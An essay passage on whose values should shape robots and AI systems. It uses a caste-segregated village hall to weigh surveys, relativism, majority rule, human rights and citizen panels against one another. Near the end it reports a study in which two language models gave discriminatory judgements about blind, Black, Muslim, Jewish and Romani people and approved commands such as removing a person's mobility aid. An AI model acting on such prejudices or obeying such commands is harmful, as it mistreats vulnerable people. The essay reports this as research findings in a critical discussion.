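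Members of one household may also want different things. Suppose a married couple shares a room, and the wife wants their children to know when she misses a tablet, but the husband doesn't want them to know when he does. The robot can tell the children about her tablets and not his, because each person decides about their own information. This fails if they disagree about whether the robot's microphone should be on, because it would pick up both of them.

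Staff have duties as well as preferences. If the woman teaches the robot to keep her tablets secret, and it keeps them secret from the nurses too, they may give her a second dose or miss a dangerous pattern.

The five policies can each handle part of this work. One rule for all the manufacturer's robots could require them to report dangerous omissions to a nurse. The care home, with its residents and staff, could decide what the robot may record in shared rooms and what it may say where others can hear. Within those limits, the woman would decide what the robot tells her daughter, and the robot would ask until it knew her wishes. This arrangement gives the most say to the people each decision affects most, which is itself a value judgement. A community that regards illness as a family matter might divide these decisions differently.

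### Norms that change after deployment

A robot may stay in a home for years, but the answers behind its behaviour don't change after they are collected. Public norms about many behaviours change slowly, but people's ratings of crying in public rose by more than half a point in twenty years. Individuals can change their minds overnight. After a stroke, for example, the woman may want her daughter to know everything. At least one current test of norm learning, *NormGym*, doesn't cover such changes, because its hidden rule stays the same throughout each episode.

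One remedy is for the robot to give old evidence less weight. Suppose each refusal counts for half as much after six months and a quarter as much after a year. Three refusals would then count as three quarters of one refusal a year later. The chance that the woman likes to share would go from 6% back up to 59%, because the national default counts for more as her own answers lose weight. A robot that acted on the default would return to the stereotype. But the chance that she wants the next item shared is 55%, and with the harms used earlier, the robot would ask her again at that level.

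National and institutional defaults need new surveys. The company would ask a fresh sample from the target population identically worded questions and compare the results with the earlier ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 60% to 50%, it needs about 385 randomly chosen people in each survey. A care home can ask all its residents again, including those who have moved in since the last vote.

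It would also help to interview some of the same people each time. If support changes in the fresh samples but hardly anyone in the repeated group has changed their mind, different people have probably moved in. If the repeated group has changed too, people's views have changed. The company should survey people with and without robots separately, since users get used to a robot's behaviour and may stop objecting to it. Their tolerance is relevant to whether to keep a setting in their own homes, but it is poor evidence of what a new resident will accept on the first day.

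A fixed schedule would miss sudden changes, so some events should also trigger a check, such as a new law on medical privacy, a run of complaints or a rise in the number of users who override a setting. Overrides are easy to count, but they come only from people who know how to change the setting, so a resident who can't find the menu will look satisfied in the company's records.

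## Whose judgements ought to count?

Even if a company surveyed every resident, including the one who never found the settings menu, and got an accurate picture of what they approve of, it still wouldn't know whether they are right to approve of it. This matters most when people approve of treating their neighbours as inferiors.

Suppose a village hall buys a robot to serve tea and fetch things on request. By local custom, members of one caste get their tea last, in separate cups, and nobody takes orders from them. They make up 15% of the residents. Among the other residents, 75% want the robot to follow the custom, compared with 10% in the caste itself. The share of all residents in favour is

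0.85 × 75% + 0.15 × 10% ≈ 65%

If the company asks every resident, the result has no sampling bias or margin of error. About two thirds of the village wants a robot that humiliates some of the other residents, and the company can't use better statistics to decide whether to build it.

### Approval and rightness

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, gives several reasons why an AI system should not simply do what people prefer. Many preferences concern how other people live, and some are malicious. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so someone who has had few opportunities may come to expect little and be content with it. One in ten members of the caste wanted the robot to follow the custom, but the survey cannot show whether they sincerely believe in it or have given up hoping for anything else.

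More information would help if the custom rested on a mistake, such as a belief that shared cups spread disease. But a villager can know all the facts, reason perfectly about how to get what he wants, and still want the caste kept subordinate. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a person with full information and sound reasoning about means can still have any aim, including harming others.

Developers can't avoid choosing whose judgements count by programming in what is right instead of what people believe is right. As Gabriel points out, they can only build in somebody's beliefs. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be making similar mistakes.

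### Reasons to ask people anyway

Even if a survey can't settle what is right, skipping it and hiring a good ethicist instead would be unfair to the people who have to live with the robot. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) describes the intuition that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. This is a strong reason to ask the members of the caste, but not necessarily to use a sample that matches the population. Such a sample gives them 15% of the say over a custom that burdens only them.

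Asking people can also make a decision legitimate. Gabriel argues that active endorsement makes principles binding in a way that good reasons alone do not. However, answering a survey is a weak form of endorsement. People who rate a robot's behaviour from 1 to 7 may not know that they are helping to make a rule, and residents outside the sample have not endorsed anything. A public vote that residents can later reverse would make the decision more legitimate than an equally accurate poll would.

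Finally, the people at risk from a robot know about harms that its designers overlook. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) mentions that some blind people keep household objects in a careful order, so a robot that tidies them away could cause a lot of trouble. To learn about such harms, a company needs to include the people at risk, but their exact share of the sample hardly matters.

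These arguments favour different ways of choosing participants, and two of them are in tension. Baum notes that the claim that crowds give better answers requires an independent standard of "better". The argument from fairness was supposed to spare designers from imposing such a standard.

### Decisions that come before the survey

According to Baum, designers who want an AI system to follow society's views must first decide whose views count (who has *standing*), how to measure those views, and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to society's views, because finding out what those views are already requires an answer to each question. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

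#### Standing

Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. This counts the passengers' judgements but not those of everyone else affected by the car's pollution. One study found that a self-driving car's energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on its programming, so the effect on pollution can be considerable. A home robot that learns only from its owner likewise leaves out guests and carers.

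In the village, the result depends on which population the company chooses. Suppose nobody on the hall's committee belongs to the caste, 5% of the hall's regular users do, and 30% of the country's citizens support the custom.

| Who has standing | Want the robot to follow the custom |
|---|---|
| Buyers (the committee) | 75% |
| Regular users of the hall | 72% |
| Everyone the robot may meet (all residents) | 65% |
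| All citizens of the country | 30% |

Members of the caste may stay away from the hall because of how people treat them there. A survey of the hall's users would then undercount them because the custom has driven them out. Surveying all residents would correct this but leave the majority unchanged, whereas surveying the whole country would change it.

People hundreds of miles away have almost nothing at stake in how strong the tea is or when the robot serves it, so they should probably leave those questions to the village. But a wider population has a better claim to decide whether the robot may treat some residents as inferior, because people rely on fellow citizens elsewhere to protect them from their neighbours.

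Some of the people affected can't answer a survey. Baum points out that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and that elections exclude children. A care home has a similar problem with residents who have advanced dementia. Somebody else can answer for them, but the designers then have to decide who, and a daughter and a nurse may disagree about what a resident would have wanted.

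#### Measurement and aggregation

People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that gave her a questionnaire would save energy, and a designer could defend either as reflecting her real values. In a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present, estimates of the annual discount rate ranged from −6% to infinity. A negative rate means valuing future gains more than present ones, and an infinite rate means giving the future no value.

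Observing behaviour would be the worst method for the village hall. Members of the caste wait for their tea because they have to. A robot that learned from watching them would record that they all support the custom, though a secret ballot would show that 90% of them don't.

The company then has to combine the answers. A majority vote approves the custom, while a rule that protects the worst-served group would probably reject it. Weighting answers by how strongly people feel is difficult because, as Baum notes, some people hold values they refuse to trade off against anything else. One villager may regard the custom as a sacred duty and another may regard equal treatment as sacred, so both preferences would count as infinitely strong. If the designers cap the strength of these preferences, they misrepresent what both people believe.

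Baum is right that designers can't avoid ethical choices by deferring to society. He concludes that this weakens the case for deferring and makes ethical views chosen in advance more attractive. But a designer who chooses an ethical view alone gives standing only to themselves, as Baum himself says. If a company instead asks people for their views and publishes its reasons for including them, the people it left out can at least object to those reasons.

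### Is the custom right because the village accepts it?

Moral relativists hold that conduct is right or wrong only relative to the standards of some community. In the simplest version of this view, the robot should follow the custom because the village accepts it.

The view appeals to people who have seen outsiders present their own values as universal. Martin, Clancy and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why do we Need Norm Sensitive Design?* that the lists of values used in technology design come mainly from Western philosophy. One such value is patient autonomy. They write that in China, respecting it can mean seeking consent from the whole family, and that doctors often tell relatives about a terminal illness but not the patient. Some of their evidence is weaker. They repeat a claim that Chinese has no word for justice, although modern Chinese has one.

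Differences like these give a company good reason to doubt its own list of values, but they don't show that every local standard is right. Two doctors can disagree about a diagnosis without both being correct. A relativist would answer that a blood test could prove one of the doctors wrong, and that ethics has no equivalent test.

Even so, the relativist has to say which community sets the standard. The custom is right by the village's standard but wrong by that of the caste or the whole country, so the relativist still faces Baum's question about standing. A company that follows the custom out of respect for local culture is taking sides between two groups of locals.

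The simple version also implies that a villager who campaigns against the custom is wrong until she persuades most of her neighbours. Relativists can sensibly reply that a community's standards include deeper commitments, such as hospitality, and that she can appeal to these while still in the minority. But then even a relativist can't find out what is right just by counting who approves.

### The case for the majority

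One can also support majority rule while accepting that the majority is sometimes wrong. People disagree about what is right, a village needs some way to decide, and voting gives everyone equal weight. Gabriel adds that more people tend to live by rules they have endorsed under majority rule, and that some philosophers expect groups to decide better than individuals.

A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet shows when that expectation is justified. Suppose there is a correct answer and 101 people vote independently. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but that falls to about 2% if each has a 40% chance. A prejudice that most villagers grew up with could easily push their chance below half, and adding voters would then make the majority more likely to be wrong. The villagers also learned the custom from one another,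 so their judgements are not independent.

Majority rule is easier to accept when people take turns losing. Someone outvoted on the robot's speaking volume may win the vote on its working hours. But members of a minority caste will lose every vote about caste unless the others change their minds, and they can't leave the caste to join the majority.

### Limits that no local vote can remove

Human rights are the best-known proposal for limits on what a majority may decide. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights grants its rights without distinction of sex, birth or social origin, which conflicts with the custom. Gabriel also thinks technologies may need built-in limits when a practice is oppressive, even if the practice has wide local support.

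Critics object that human rights are a Western product. Gabriel replies that scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought, and that people can support the same rights for different reasons. In the village, 90% of the caste want to be served like everyone else, and their view should also count when judging whether equality is a foreign idea there.

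Human rights also give little guidance on everyday conduct. Gabriel explains that rights against harm have wide support but leave most decisions open, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly bind states, not companies that make robots. Neither point matters much for the tea, because the limit only has to rule out service by caste. The village can still decide whether to serve guests in order of arrival or seating. Many countries also have discrimination laws that bind private businesses. India's constitution, for example, bans caste discrimination, and a village vote does not change that ban.

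A harder case is a woman who asks her home robot to follow her husband's instructions whenever they conflict with hers. If the robot refused, it would override her choice in the name of her equality. It could do as she asks, provided she can change her mind at any time and it doesn't apply the same rule to her daughter or female guests. But if her husband pressured her into asking, the robot would be helping him control her. A sensible limit is to keep a few functions, such as calling for help, that nobody else can switch off, even with her permission.

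### Germany's rule against weighing lives by age

Expert committees can also set limits. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) wrote 20 rules for the transport ministry. For accidents that a car can't avoid, the commission prohibited any distinction based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also said that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, and that people who create the risk must not sacrifice uninvolved people. Commission member Christoph Lütge based the ban on human dignity in TUM's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, the government adopted an action plan two months later to implement the rules.

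The commission finished its report more than a year before the Moral Machine's results showed a strong preference for sparing the young, so it did not knowingly overrule that preference. But the results would hardly have changed its reasoning, because an argument from dignity doesn't depend on how many people accept it.

One serious argument against the ban, at least as it applies to age, is that everyone who is old was once young, so a rule that favours the young can give every person a better chance of a full life. Unlike a rule about sex or caste, it doesn't permanently divide people into favoured and disfavoured groups. The same reasoning helps explain why serving tea to the oldest guests first seems harmless, since anyone who lives long enough gets a turn. Defenders of the ban can reply that having been young does not compensate an 80-year-old whom the car kills, and that the state should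 not rank lives at all.

The commission's 14 members decided this for the whole country. They included several law professors, philosophers, a Catholic bishop, the head of a consumer federation, the president of Germany's automobile club, a Daimler board member and Volkswagen's head of research. No member represented an organisation for pedestrians, cyclists or disabled people. The members' reasons may still be good, and they did protect people outside the car. But people without a representative had to rely on the members to consider their interests, and voters can't easily replace an expert committee that gets something wrong.

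### Discrimination that nobody voted for

A ban on ranking people works only if the robot's model complies with it. Azeem and colleagues tested whether two language models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the smaller Mistral 7B, would treat people differently in tasks that robotics researchers had already studied. Each prompt described a task, inserted a personal characteristic and offered a fixed set of options. For example, the options for a manufacturing robot's trust in "a blind person" were low, medium and high. The team then calculated how likely each model was to choose each option.

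| Judgement | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust as a work partner | Blind, mute and paralysed people; "gypsy" | Black and nonspeaking people; people of ten nationalities, including Nigerian and Vietnamese |
| Dirty office | People with ADHD, children and teenagers; "gypsy" | Black people |
| High security risk | Iraqi people | Black, Arab, Muslim, Jewish and deaf people, among others |

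When choosing a facial expression, Mistral 7B picked disgust for Jewish, Muslim, Christian and Iraqi people, and happiness or surprise for most others. GPT-3.5 picked sadness for blind and paralysed people, which many disabled people find demeaning. In the cleanliness task, "gypsy" led to worse predictions than "Romani", although both refer to the same people, apparently because the models had learned a prejudice attached to the word.

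King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that every model in the published study was prone to discrimination and approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. Some of the commands involved taking away a person's mobility aid. A robot that does whatever its user says would give no weight to the judgement of the person who needs the aid. Prejudices in the training text are enough to produce such results, even if no community or rater approved them.

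Both models in the discrimination test are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current robots. The test also involved no physical robot, used one wording per task, and stated the person's characteristic in the prompt. Many robots' instructions could omit such personal details, but a vision-language model can recognise a headscarf or a wheelchair in an image, so developers still need to test whether these change its behaviour. They could show it two scenes that differ only in the person's apparent sex, religion or disability and compare what it does.

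Even this test needs a value judgement about which differences are wrong. When setting rescue priorities, both models often gave low priority to white and able-bodied people. Azeem and colleagues consider these results mostly positive, because other groups are more vulnerable in disasters. The German commission's rule covers car accidents, but if it also covered rescue, it would forbid the distinction. A developer who wants to remove discrimination must therefore decide whether fairness means ignoring a disability or taking account of the extra danger it brings.

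### Agreement among people who disagree

Gabriel proposes that developers look for principles that people with different moral views can all accept for their own reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*. One villager might accept equal service because she believes God created everyone equal, another because he values human dignity, and a third because everybody paid for the hall. Gabriel doesn't think developers should look for the one true morality and program it into machines, because even if they found it, they could not convince everyone and would end up imposing it on people who hold other reasonable beliefs.

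Such agreement can be shallow. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found broad agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but large differences in what people meant by these words. "Fairness" may require a robot to use the same procedure for everyone or to make everyone equally well off. The largest share of the guidelines came from companies, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia were under-represented, so even the agreement on words is less global than it looks.

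The village raises a deeper problem for Gabriel's approach, which starts from the idea that people are free and equal. A committed defender of caste denies this, so a consensus that includes everyone has to leave that person's view out. Gabriel could reply that an agreement can't be fair if some of the parties count for less than others. This reply is convincing, but it makes equality a condition of the agreement rather than something the parties discover by agreeing.

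#### Choosing without knowing your caste

Rawls also proposed a thought experiment that Gabriel applies to AI. People choose principles from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing their own position in society or their moral beliefs, so they can't favour themselves.

It may seem obvious that nobody would choose the custom under these conditions, but that depends on how people handle risk. Suppose the custom gives each of the other residents 1 unit of satisfaction and costs each member of the caste 5. Someone behind the veil has a 15% chance of belonging to the caste, so the expected value is

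0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = +0.10

A person who cared only about expected value would accept the custom. Rawls thought people should not gamble like this with their basic position in life, and should compare the worst positions instead. The worst position under the custom is to be served last from a separate cup, which is worse than equal service, so people who followed Rawls would reject the custom.

The same conclusion follows if we exclude the 1 unit, which comes from the satisfaction of seeing other people kept in their place. Gabriel thinks this kind of preference should not count automatically. Without it, the expected value falls to −0.75, and even a gambler would reject the custom. Either way, somebody has to add a moral judgement that isn't in the survey data.

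The veil of ignorance is less helpful for deciding a robot's everyday manners. People behind it would probably agree, as Gabriel also expects, that a robot should be safe and under some human control, but they would have no particular reason to prefer that it knock twice rather than three times.

### Panels of citizens

For questions that such principles leave open, a company could ask a representative panel to hear evidence, discuss it and recommend a rule. Discussion might change some minds in the village, because anyone who wants to keep the separate cups would have to explain why to someone who drinks from one.

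The panel could also work badly. A panel of 24 residents would on average include three or four members of the caste, who might not dare to contradict the others. Baum warns that groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and that people thinking alone have produced much of the best moral philosophy. Organisers could invite more members of the caste, let them meet separately first and use secret ballots. They would also have to decide beforehand whether the panel may recommend the custom. If human rights or the law already rule it out, they should say so and ask the panel about things it can decide.

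### Public input and the final say

AI developers have tried versions of this for chatbots. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers collected principles from a representative sample of American adults and used them to write a constitution for a language model. According to Anthropic, participants used the online platform Polis to vote on other people's suggestions and add their own. The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the one Anthropic was using for its Claude models. The first model did better on a test of social bias and equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

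This is some evidence against the fear that public input will fill a model with prejudice. However, the researchers had to turn the suggestions into a constitution, and all the participants lived in one country. The result doesn't show what would happen in a place where most people support an unequal custom.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Participants didn't discuss the issues with each other or read the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen. An AI model ranked the same answers based on its interpretation of the Model Spec, and its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political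 content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

Researchers and an AI model turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it said that changes to its highest-level rules were less likely. It lists legitimacy among the exercise's limitations.

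A company has good reasons not to promise to do whatever 1,000 people say. Participants judged single answers and didn't consider, for example, whether a permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier. A company that followed every result might also have to adopt something like the village custom. But when the company can reject any proposal, participants only advise it, and people who object to the outcome have nobody independent to appeal to.

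In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) say that developers consult some outsiders about AI constitutions, but employees still do most of the writing. No democratic process approves these documents, and no independent body settles disputes about what they mean. General-purpose models can now control robots, so rules that a company wrote for a chatbot may also affect whom a robot serves first in a village hall.

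Governments could make part of the decision. McMullan and Frazier argue that an American law dictating the values in a company's constitution would probably violate the right to free speech, but they think laws about conduct are more likely to survive in court. A ban on robots that serve people according to caste or sex would be a law about conduct, because it would regulate what the robot does without restricting what the company writes.
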